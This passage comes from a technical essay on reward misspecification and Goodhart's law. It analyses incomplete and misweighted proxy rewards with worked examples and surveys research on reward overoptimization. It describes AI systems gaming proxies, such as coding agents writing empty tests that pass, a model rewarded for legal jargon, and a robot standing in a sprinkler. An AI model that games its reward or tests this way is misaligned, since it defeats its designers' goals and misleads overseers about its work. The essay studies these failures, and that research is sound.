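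Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proof does not use the assumption that the true reward rises with every attribute. The theorem therefore also covers substitution. If people care only about x and the proxy measures only y, the system drives x to its minimum, however well x and y were correlated beforehand.

Ending at the lower bounds isn't always bad, since the bounds may be high or gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. The condition for unlimited harm in Theorem 2 is that, for every number u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true reward of at least u form a *compact* set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has a true reward below u.

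Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. That is, for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it leaves out and any level u, the true reward ends up at or below u if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

Among the feasible states with a true reward of at least u, one has the highest proxy reward, because the set is compact. From that state, the system can raise the proxy reward further by lowering the unmentioned attribute a little and raising a mentioned one. The new state must have a true reward below u, because no state at or above u has a higher proxy reward than the starting state. So as the system approaches the maximum of the proxy, its true reward ends up below u.

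For the converse, suppose the set is not compact for some u. Then some attribute can go to plus or minus infinity through feasible states whose true reward is at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that the system can maximize while repeatedly returning to such states, so the damage is not guaranteed.

### The recommender example

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Because well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

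The best feasible state sets every attribute to 5, for a true reward of 20. Maximizing the proxy instead sets the two attributes it includes to about 7.07 each and the others to 0, for a true reward of about 14.1. If the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, maximizing the proxy lowers the true reward from 18 to about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true reward rose, then levelled off and fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

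However, the harm in this example is limited, because the feasible set is a ball of radius 10, where the true reward can't fall below −20. The example also breaks one of the model's assumptions. The square of an attribute grows as the attribute falls below 0, so lowering diversity past that point uses up resources instead of freeing them. The system therefore stops at 0 even if the lower bound is far below that.

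### A budget for four roads

A different constraint shows the unlimited case. Suppose a city spends up to €4 million a year on four roads, and the condition of road i is sᵢ = ln xᵢ, where xᵢ is the spending on it in millions. Each doubling of the spending on a road then improves its condition by 0.69. The true reward is s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, and the budget requires

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4

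This meets the compactness condition. No road's condition can exceed ln 4 (about 1.39), so if the total is at least u, no road's condition can be below u − 4.16.

The best plan spends €1 million on each road. Every condition is then 0, and so is the true reward. If the proxy gives the roads positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1, an extra euro on road i raises the proxy in proportion to wᵢ/xᵢ. The system moves money between roads until this ratio is the same for all of them, so it spends €4wᵢ million on road i. The table shows the results as the weights on roads 3 and 4 shrink.

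| Weights on roads 1 to 4 | Spending on each of roads 1 and 2 | Spending on each of roads 3 and 4 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | €1 million | €1 million | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | €1.6 million | €400,000 | −0.89 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | €1.96 million | €40,000 | −5.09 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | €1.996 million | €4,000 | −9.66 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | Almost €2 million | The minimum allowed | About 1.39 + 2b |

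In the last row, b is the lower bound on the condition of roads 3 and 4. If b is −10, which means spending €45 a year on each, the true reward is −18.6. If b is −20, it is −38.6.

As the small weights approach zero, misweighting gradually becomes omission. Each tenfold cut in these weights adds about 4.6 to the loss, so the loss grows without limit. But if spending has no lower bound, a zero weight still differs from a tiny one. Any positive weight gives a best plan with a finite loss, while a zero weight gives no best plan, because the system can always gain a little by cutting spending on roads 3 and 4 again.

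These gains soon become tiny. Lowering the condition of both roads from −10 to −20 raises the proxy s₁ + s₂ by less than 0.00005 and lowers the true reward by 20. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes omission in general as trading arbitrarily large damage to the omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. The budget example fits that description, but the recommender example doesn't.

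With a lower bound, a very small weight can have the same effect as a weight of zero. If b is −10, a system whose proxy gives roads 3 and 4 a weight of 0.00001 each cuts their spending to €45, as it would with any smaller weight, including zero.

### The same proxy with no zero weights

The proxy s₁ + s₂ omits two attributes, but another list of features hides this. Let the features be s₁ − s₃, s₂ − s₄, s₃ and s₄, so that the first two measure how much better road 1 is than road 3 and road 2 than road 4. The proxy is the sum of all four features:

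s₁ + s₂ = (s₁ − s₃) + (s₂ − s₄) + s₃ + s₄

The true reward has weights of 1, 1, 2 and 2 on the same features. The proxy now looks mildly misweighted, since it includes every feature and its only error is giving two of them half their true weight.

With a lower bound of −10, the system still spends €45 on each of roads 3 and 4. The first two features are then about 10.69 and the others are −10, so the true reward is 2 × 10.69 − 4 × 10, or about −18.6, as before. Halving the weights on s₃ and s₄ in the original list would have lowered the true reward by only 0.24.

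The wording of the theorems depends on the list of features, because the proxy is incomplete under the old list but not under the new one. The model's assumptions about the true reward and the cost allow the new list, since both increase when any new feature increases. But the harm is the same under both lists, so something that doesn't depend on the list must explain it.

### What the proxy ignores

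Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't discuss which changes of features leave their results intact. The argument that follows about the choice of a feature list is derived from their model and isn't one of their results.

We first ignore the lower bounds and call a direction of change *unlimited* if the system can keep moving that way forever from any feasible state. A steady rise in any road's condition eventually pushes the cost of that road alone above €4 million, but the total cost never grows if no road's condition rises. The unlimited directions are therefore exactly those in which no road's condition rises and at least one road's condition falls.

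For a direction d = (d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄), a linear reward with weights w changes by w·d per step. The true reward has positive weights, so it falls along every unlimited direction. A proxy with positive weights also falls along these directions, so its loss is finite. As a road gets worse, each further drop in its condition frees less money, and eventually the money no longer makes up for the drop.

The proxy s₁ + s₂ doesn't change when road 3 gets worse on its own, so the system can let road 3 deteriorate forever and spend the money saved on roads 1 and 2. When spending on roads 3 and 4 is down to €45 each, an extra euro spent on either would do about 44,000 times as much good as one spent on road 1 or road 2, but it would not raise the proxy.

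Under any choice of features, the proxy stays constant along an unlimited direction in which the true reward falls, because whether a reward changes between two outcomes doesn't depend on the features used to write it. In the new list, when s₃ falls by 1 on its own, s₁ − s₃ rises by 1. The proxy changes by 1 − 1 = 0 and the true reward by 1 − 2 = −1, just as they do in the original list.

A negative weight is even worse than a zero weight, because the proxy then rises as the road gets worse. For the four roads, the loss is finite exactly when the proxy has a positive weight on every attribute.

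Including something that shouldn't count does less harm. Suppose nobody uses road 4, so the true reward is s₁ + s₂ + s₃, but the proxy gives all four roads equal weight. The system wastes €1 million on road 4, and the true reward is 0 instead of about 0.86. If the proxy instead replaces s₃ with s₄, the loss has no limit, because the proxy omits s₃.

### Why only one list fits

The unlimited directions are exactly those in which no original attribute rises. The list with s₁ − s₃ lacks this property, because s₁ − s₃ rises as road 3 gets worse, which can go on forever. The only other lists with the property are the original attributes with their units or order changed.

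An unlimited direction is an *edge* if it is not the sum of two unlimited directions that point different ways. A fall in s₃ alone is an edge. If two unlimited directions add up to it, neither can include a fall in any other attribute, because no rise is available to cancel that fall, so both must be falls in s₃ alone. A fall in both s₃ and s₄ is not an edge, because it is the sum of a fall in s₃ and a fall in s₄. There are therefore four edges, each a fall in one attribute alone.

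Suppose another list of four features has the same property. By the same reasoning, each edge is a fall in one new feature alone. The edges are directions of change in the world, so they are the same four directions whichever list describes them. A fall in one new feature alone must therefore be a fall in one original attribute alone. This is possible only if each new feature is an original attribute multiplied by a positive number.

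If the new features are As, each row and each column of the matrix A has exactly one non-zero entry, and that entry is positive. Such a matrix can only rescale and reorder the attributes. As the earlier comparison of admissible changes showed, these changes keep omission, addition, substitution and misweighting distinct. The limits on what the system can do in this environment therefore determine the list of features, except for their units and names.

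### Feasible sets that fix no list

The argument depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the recommender example, the set is a ball, which has no unlimited directions and stays the same when the attributes are rotated. The loss therefore depends only on the angle between the proxy's weights and the true weights, and omitting an attribute matters only through its effect on that angle. The proxy that omits diversity and well-being makes an angle of 45 degrees with the true weights and ends with a true reward of 14.1. A proxy that includes all four attributes, with weights of 6.46, 1, 1 and 1, has the same angle and ends with the same true reward.

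A feasible set can also have unlimited directions without singling out one list of features. Ito and Lourenço (2022), in *Automorphisms of rank-one generated hyperbolicity cones and their derivative relaxations*, study the linear maps that carry a cone of directions exactly onto itself. One cone they discuss, the second-order cone, is shaped like an ice-cream cone when there are three features. Every straight line from its tip along its side is an edge. Rotating the cone around its axis leaves it unchanged, so its shape gives no reason to prefer any three edges to the others.

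In an example of Neth's, leaving x out of the proxy does no harm. The true reward is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the only resource limit is that x + y is at most 5. If the lower bound on x is −10, the best state under both the proxy and the true reward is x = −10 and y = 15, with a true reward of 20. The system gives up one unit of x for each unit of y it gains, and this trade always raises the true reward. The compactness condition fails because, under the resource limit alone, the true reward rises along an unlimited direction. The unlimited directions fill half a plane, which has no corner, so they don't fix a pair of features either.

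### When losses are finite

In practice, a city can't spend less than one cent on a road. Once every attribute has a lower bound, the feasible set for the four roads is bounded and every loss is finite. The lower bounds still single out the original axes, because each bound limits a single attribute. But leaving out an attribute may no longer be worse than giving it too little weight.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently from the true reward. They show that when the feasible set is bounded, the harm such proxies can do depends on its *Pareto frontier*, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any level η below the best true reward, some such proxy is certain to push the true reward down to η or lower in the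 limit of strong optimization if and only if some state on the frontier has a true reward of η or lower.

The best state under an increasing proxy must lie on the frontier, because anywhere else the system could raise one attribute without lowering another. The harder part of the proof is constructing, for any point on the frontier, an increasing proxy whose only maximum is there. In one example, a restaurant's system is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

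For the four roads with a lower bound of −10, the worst state on the frontier is one where one road gets nearly all the money and the others get €45 each. Its true reward is about −28.6. A proxy can lead to this state by putting a weight of 0.00001 on each of three roads and the rest on the fourth. This misweighting does more harm than leaving out roads 3 and 4, which results in a true reward of −18.6. Misweighting still can't lead to the worst feasible state, where every road gets €45 and the true reward is −40, because that state is not on the frontier. Cross and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that harmful proxies exist, and not how likely training is to produce one.

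When attributes have a lower bound, maximizing an incomplete proxy can also increase the true reward. Neth takes a true reward of x + y, where neither attribute can be negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who starts with 2 of each gains slightly, from a total of 4 to about 4.25, but someone who starts with 3 of each loses. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximizing the proxy helps.

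Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which doesn't need unlimited losses. It requires that some unmentioned feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. If the city currently spends €1 million on each road, the condition holds for road 3, because with that road at −10, even the best use of the remaining money gives a true reward of about −9.1, compared with 0 today.

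Finite losses can still be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* limits all rewards to between −1 and 1 and calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. The threshold lies between the result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward and the usually much worse result of competently optimizing an unrelated reward. In its electricity grid example, a highly capable coding system leaves the grid as valuable as it was under human management if it does nothing, but could do great harm by optimizing a faulty proxy.

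### How the scales matter

Whether a loss counts as unlimited also depends on how people measure the true reward. Neth notes that the compactness condition rules out every true reward with a lowest possible value. For example, if z is the sum of the four road conditions, the reward 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) ranks all spending plans as z does but lies between 0 and 1. The system does the same damage to the roads, but the loss under this reward can't exceed 0.5. Actual Balance avoids this problem because it depends only on how the true reward ranks states.

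The scale of the attributes matters too. If the city describes the roads by the money it spends on them instead of their condition, the feasible set is all non-negative amounts that add up to at most €4 million. That set is bounded, so it has no unlimited directions, although the roads haven't changed. The true reward becomes a sum of logarithms, which isn't linear in spending. The argument for a unique list therefore assumes a scale on which the true reward is linear, and it excludes only linear mixtures of the attributes on that scale.

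### When people value something else

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the attributes people value are also the ones that compete for resources. The two sets could easily differ. Suppose a city divides €2 million between resurfacing and snow clearing. Let a and c be the logarithms of the amounts spent on resurfacing and snow clearing, in millions. Drivers value speed, which is a + c, and safety, which is a + 2c. The true reward is speed plus safety, or 2a + 3c.

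A proxy that measures only speed leaves out one of the two things drivers care about, but it has positive weights on both a and c, so the system has no reason to neglect either. The system spends €1 million on each, which gives a true reward of 0. The best plan spends €800,000 on resurfacing and €1.2 million on snow clearing, which gives a true reward of about 0.10.

This error is an omission in the drivers' list but a misweighting in the list that the budget fixes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't apply to speed and safety, because the cost doesn't always rise with each of them. The budget's list correctly implies that the loss is finite, but it contains neither of the features that drivers value.

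## Whether the label predicts how optimization fails

When the limits on action fix one list of features, as the budget does for the four roads, the type of error tells an engineer whether the loss is limited. It would be more useful if the type also revealed which Goodhart mechanism to expect. A short argument suggests that it can't do so on its own:

1. How a proxy fails depends only on the proxy reward, the true reward, the environment and the optimizer, meaning the method that searches for a high-scoring policy.
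2. Describing the two rewards in other features changes none of these.
3. The type of error can change with the description.

In the highway merge, for instance, the system stops on the ramp whichever of the four labels the designer uses.

Any two linearly independent rewards differ by a misweighting under some list of features. So if misweightings always failed in the same way, whatever the list, almost every faulty proxy would fail that way.

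The argument doesn't rule out that labels based on one particular list of features reliably predict how optimization fails. Similarly, water freezes at 32 degrees in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius, and a forecaster who always uses Fahrenheit can still predict ice from the temperature.

### Learners that depend on the description

Describing a finished reward with different features doesn't change the reward. But if a program learns the reward from data, the choice of features can affect what it learns.

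*Ridge regression* is a standard method of fitting weights that penalizes large ones. For the two speeds v (highway) and u (ramp), it picks the weights that minimize

Σ(R − w₁v − w₂u)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The sum is over the days residents have rated, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If v and u average zero and are uncorrelated, the fitted weight on each is its true weight times S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of that feature's squared readings.

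Let the true reward be v + u, with each speed measured from its own average. Residents accurately rate four days, which cover every combination of the two speeds being 10 km/h above or below average. S is 400 for both speeds. With λ = 400, both fitted weights are 0.5, so the program learns the true reward at half scale and the system merges.

Suppose the city keeps the same ratings and method but records the ramp speed in metres per second instead of km/h. The ramp speed's true weight becomes 3.6 and its S falls to about 31, so its fitted weight is 0.26, or 0.07 per km/h. Merging, with 50 km/h on the highway and 40 km/h on the ramp, scores about 28. Waiting, with 60 km/h on the highway and 0 on the ramp, scores 30, so the system waits.

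The labels still don't predict what ridge regression learns, because the two are sensitive to different changes in the features. Changing the features' units can alter what ridge regression learns, but it never alters the type of an existing error. Rotating the features can turn an omission into an addition without changing the reward that ridge regression learns, because its penalty depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same under rotation.

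Some learners are sensitive to rotations too. *Lasso* penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, and often sets some weights to exactly zero. It therefore tends to omit features from whatever list it is given.

What a neural network learns also depends on its architecture, its starting values and the rule for when to stop training, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions. The argument holds only if "the optimizer" includes all of these. Changing the driving network's input from ramp speed to total speed would then count as changing the optimizer, but rewriting the reward formula would not.

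### Noise

Regressional Goodhart requires a proxy that equals the goal plus unrelated error. Both misweightings and omissions can produce this. Suppose a city tries out many signal timings. Let f₁ and f₂ be the minutes that a timing saves drivers on highways and on local streets, and let the two vary independently, following bell curves with a variance of 1. The true reward is R = f₁ + f₂, and the proxy is

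P = R + c(f₁ − f₂) = (1 + c)f₁ + (1 − c)f₂

The sum and the difference of two such features are independent, so the added term is independent noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the average gain in true reward per extra point of proxy reward in this case as Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(noise)), which equals 1/(1 + c²) here.

| c | Proxy weights on f₁ and f₂ | Type of error | True gain per proxy point |
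|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | None | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | Misweighting | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.9, 0.1 | Misweighting | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | Omission | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 2.1, −0.1 | Misweighting, with one wrong sign | 0.45 |

The gain falls smoothly as the noise grows, with no abrupt change at the omission, and it stays positive even after one weight has the wrong sign. If this were the only mechanism, choosing timings with higher proxy rewards would always raise the average true reward.

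### Tails

The effect of strong selection depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of G. They then ask whether M and G are still correlated among the options with the highest values of M.

If the goal G and the error ξ both follow bell curves, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some threshold, and further selection neither raises nor lowers the goal. If the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the correlation can become negative, and further selection then lowers the goal.

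In such heavy-tailed cases, even a high overall correlation gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

The type of reward error doesn't determine how likely extreme errors are. Suppose a website wants good articles but rewards quality plus the number of shares, and the two are independent. The error is an added feature whether shares follow a bell curve or a power law. With a bell curve, the highest-scoring articles are still better than average, but with a power law, the very highest-scoring are mostly ones that happened to spread widely, and their quality is close to average.

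Error that is independent of the goal can't make the selected options worse than average, however heavy its tail. An option with a higher goal value is at least as likely to pass any threshold on M, so the expected goal value of the options that pass is at least the overall average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error does depend on the goal, with extreme errors most common where the goal value is lowest. Strong selection then lowers the expected goal value without limit, although the average error is zero at every goal value.

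In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the goal and the error to depend on each other. They distinguish four outcomes that can occur as the threshold on M rises.

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation approaches zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
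| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a goal and an error that follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c. They show that if a is larger than b, the expected goal when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This grows without limit as m rises, so the outcome is benign. In the table of signal timings, the proxy with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 has a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0, so the expected goal is about 0.8m.

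Allowing the error to depend on the goal also removes a problem with scale. Doubling a proxy doesn't change how it ranks options, so selecting the top 1% achieves the same goal value. But the error M − G changes from ξ to G + 2ξ, which is correlated with the goal. Whether the error is independent therefore depends on the proxy's units.

In their example of the strong outcome, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Raising the threshold on M therefore selects mostly for large errors, and the expected goal approaches zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter when their shape parameter is 3, and to about an eighth when it is 4, which gives a lighter tail.

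Errors with the same label can lead to different outcomes in practice too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model for legal reasoning trained on a proxy that rewards surface features, such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so optimizing the proxy was useless but did little harm by this measure. The true reward fell sharply when Pan and colleagues tested another substitution, rewarding speed instead of commute time.

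### Extreme cases

Extremal Goodhart can also occur with either type of error. Suppose the true reward for a chatbot's answer rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by one point per 100 words. The proxy gives one point per 100 words at any length. The two rewards are identical on answers of up to 300 words, so data on those answers can't reveal the fault. Optimizing the proxy might produce answers of 2,000 words, which score 20 on the proxy and −14 on the true reward.

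If the features are length and quality, the proxy is a substitution, because it measures length instead of quality. But the designer could instead choose "words up to 300" and "words beyond 300" as the features, both counted in hundreds of words. The true weights are 1 and −1 and the proxy weights are 1 and 1, so the error is a misweighting.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the drop in true reward in its experiments to extremal Goodhart. It compares extremal Goodhart failures to a reward model that takes a correct pattern too far, and also to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies that leave out relevant features.

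### Causes and signs

The same paper uses answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In the extremal version, longer answers are better throughout the training data but not beyond some length. In the causal version, length accompanies quality without causing it, so adding length alone never helps. A user would see much the same thing in both cases, as answers keep getting longer but stop getting better.

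That question has no clear answer, because a system can lengthen a response with facts or with padding. Length is therefore an ill-defined cause, like total cholesterol. We could instead count informative words, i, and padding words, p, so that the proxy is i + p. If padding is harmless, the true reward is i and the error is the addition of p. If each padding word cancels half the benefit of an informative one, the true reward is i − 0.5p and the error is a misweighting of p. In both cases, the system adds padding because the proxy rewards it.

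The choice of variables also affects how the mechanism is classified. If length is a single variable, the system has exploited a correlation that isn't causal. If the variables are i and p, one could say instead that ordinary answers contain little padding and that the system has moved to an extreme where the usual relationship fails. The mechanism therefore depends partly on the description, as the type of reward error does, which makes a fixed mapping between the two even less likely.

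*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the mechanisms to coding agents, and its examples also show how hard they are to tell apart. Its example of extremal Goodhart is tests that cover lines of code without testing their logic, and its example of causal Goodhart is tests that pass without the work that normally makes code correct. An agent could produce both with the same file of empty tests. The paper's example of regressional Goodhart is an agent that is told to make code fast and makes it fast but impossible to maintain. This involves no random error, so Manheim and Garrabrant would probably not call it regressional.

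### Rewarding a means to an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a failure that fits the causal mechanism well. Their model is the one behind Van Roy's earlier example of a system that stays in a middle state forever. It has three states, called common (reward 0), instrumental (reward −1) and terminal (reward M, a large number). At each step in the common state, the system has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. The terminal state leads back to the common one.

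With M = 100 and ε = 0.001, the best policy always moves on. It spends about 1,000 steps in the common state for each visit to the other two, so its average reward is about 0.1 per step. The worst policy stays in the instrumental state and earns −1 per step.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 0.2 instead of −1. Moving on still earns an average proxy reward of about 0.1, while staying earns 0.2, so the system stays, which is the worst possible policy. An error of 1.2 points in one state, on a scale that runs up to 100, reverses the outcome.

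With one feature per state, the true weights are 0, −1 and 100 and the proxy weights are 0, 0.2 and 100. This is a misweighting, and a tiny one compared with the largest weight. Marklund and colleagues describe such errors differently, as a confusion of reward with *value*, which is the future reward that a state leads to. In their definition, the proxy is equivalent to

(1 − β) · reward + β · value

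for some β above 0. With reward and value as the features, the true weights are 1 and 0, so the error is the addition of a wrong feature. In the example, a β of just over 1.1% is enough to make the system stay.

Such a confusion can easily arise when a program learns rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may care about health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the value of the states they lead to, a standard learning method recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In their three-state model, optimizing this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely above 1 when ε is small.

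They identify two properties of an environment that make such an error dangerous. The system can only rarely visit highly rewarding states, and it can easily stay in states that lead to high rewards but are bad in themselves. An engineer can check for both without deciding which type of error the proxy contains.

### Other agents

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, and that agent can exploit wrong weights as well as wrong features. Suppose a city values filling a small pothole at €30 and a large one at €300, but pays its contractor €60 and €80. Filling them costs the contractor €40 and €100. The contractor earns €20 on each small pothole and would lose €20 on each large one, so it fills only small ones. This is a misweighting, because the city pays for the repairs it values but sets the wrong prices. If the city instead used the number of repairs as a proxy for road quality and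 paid a fixed amount for each, the contractor could profit from cheap repairs that soon fail.

### A single test for omissions and wrong weights

Other ways of predicting failure don't use a list of features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for instance, calls a reward misspecified whenever it doesn't preserve the true reward's order of preference. Skalse and colleagues use a similar idea in their definition of hackable rewards, which applies equally to omissions and wrong weights.

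In their example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, a proxy that left out one of three equally valuable rooms was harmless, but one that left out two was not. Misweighting can also be harmless or harmful. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives each a weight of 1, the rewards are not hackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they are hackable, because the proxy prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 against 1) although the kitchen alone is worth more (3 against 2.5).

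The test no longer distinguishes between most imperfect proxies when the robot can act at random. In the harmless omission, each room is worth 1 and the proxy ignores the kitchen. The robot could clean only the attic, which scores 1 on both rewards. Or it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic with a probability of 0.9, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are possible, two rewards avoid this only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Almost every imperfect proxy therefore fails the test, but the test doesn't measure how likely or how serious the damage is.

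### Measuring the angle between rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how much two rewards differ. It treats each reward as a vector with one coordinate per state-action pair, removes the parts that don't affect how the reward ranks policies, and takes the angle between the resulting vectors. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

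The experiments measured how often optimization backfires in generated grids, trees and random environments. Each environment had a random true reward R₀, and the proxies were mixtures (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, where R₁ was another random reward. Optimization pressure was then increased step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward at full pressure was lower than its highest value at lower pressure.

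Counting these failures by type of error would mean little, because the type depends on the choice of features. With R₀ and R₁ as the features, the true weights are 1 and 0 and the proxy weights are 1 − t and t, so every mixture of the two is an addition. With R₀ + R₁ and R₀ − R₁ as the features, the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the proxy weights are 0.5 and 0.5 − t, so every mixture is a misweighting, except at t = 0.5, where it is an omission.

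Karwowski and colleagues explain the failures geometrically. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which the system moves as far as it can. As the proxy's direction turns away from the true one, the system at first ends up at the same corner. Beyond some critical angle, it jumps to another corner, which may be much worse under the true reward.

The critical angle depends on the shape of the solid. In the example with the instrumental state, the set of possible averages is very flat, and an angle of about 0.6 degrees between the two rewards turns the best policy into the worst. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, where the feasible set is a ball, an angle of 45 degrees reduces the true reward by less than a third.

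The angle depends on how the designer lists states and actions, but not on the features used to write the rewards. Suppose one state has three actions, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting each list's average from its entries gives (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which are 60 degrees apart. If the designer lists the third action twice, as if a machine had two identical buttons, the angle falls to 54.7 degrees. Listing the second action twice instead raises it to 70.5 degrees.

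A second button for the same action gives the system no new outcomes, so it doesn't change the best achievable reward. But it can change the effect of limited optimization. When optimization pressure is low, both methods in the experiments choose almost evenly among the buttons, so an action with two buttons is chosen more often than an action with one.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each state and action by how often a base policy visits it. If the base policy in the example above chooses each of the three actions a third of the time, the correlation between the rewards is 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. Splitting the third action between two buttons leaves the correlation at 0.5, because the base policy still presses one of them a third of the time. But the correlation depends on how the base policy behaves. If it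 chose the first action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the correlation would be about 0.67.

They tested five environments, each with a natural base policy. For traffic, they trained a network to imitate a standard model of human driving. For COVID, the network imitated a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones, and for glucose it imitated a conventional insulin controller. The chatbot's base policy was a language model trained on example answers. The fifth environment was a simple grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. They made the base policy there by training on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions.

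In all five environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward of the base policy, policies optimized for the proxy alone, and policies optimized for the proxy with a penalty for visiting states and actions in proportions very different from the base policy's.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
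|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| COVID | Leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | A small reward model replaces a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | Adds a reward for the sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy alone reduced the true reward in every case, and the same kind of penalty prevented this for a substitution, an omission and an addition. However, the last column uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose it that way.

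A positive correlation alone clearly doesn't show that a proxy is safe. It matters more in combination with how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Let r be the correlation, and let χ² measure the difference between how often the two policies visit each state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With the same r and proxy gain but χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does things that the base policy never does.

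The base policy also explains an apparent conflict about the traffic proxy. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between speed and the true reward when they compared the totals of whole runs, using policies trained on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation when they compared individual states and actions under ordinary driving.

Liu and colleagues search for a policy that does as well as possible under the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. In a second version of their method, the true reward must also be linear in a known list of features, which leaves fewer possible rewards to guard against. The span of the features therefore contains useful information about possible failures. Rewriting the list in another basis changes the weights the method reports for the worst reward, but leaves the set of possible rewards the same.

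### Information and learning curves

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. A designer who answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions can convey at most 1,000 bits. The paper argues that a highly capable system in a complex environment would need an impractically large number of bits to be safe. Rewriting a reward in other features doesn't change the number of bits, and the argument is the same whether the missing bits concern weights or features.

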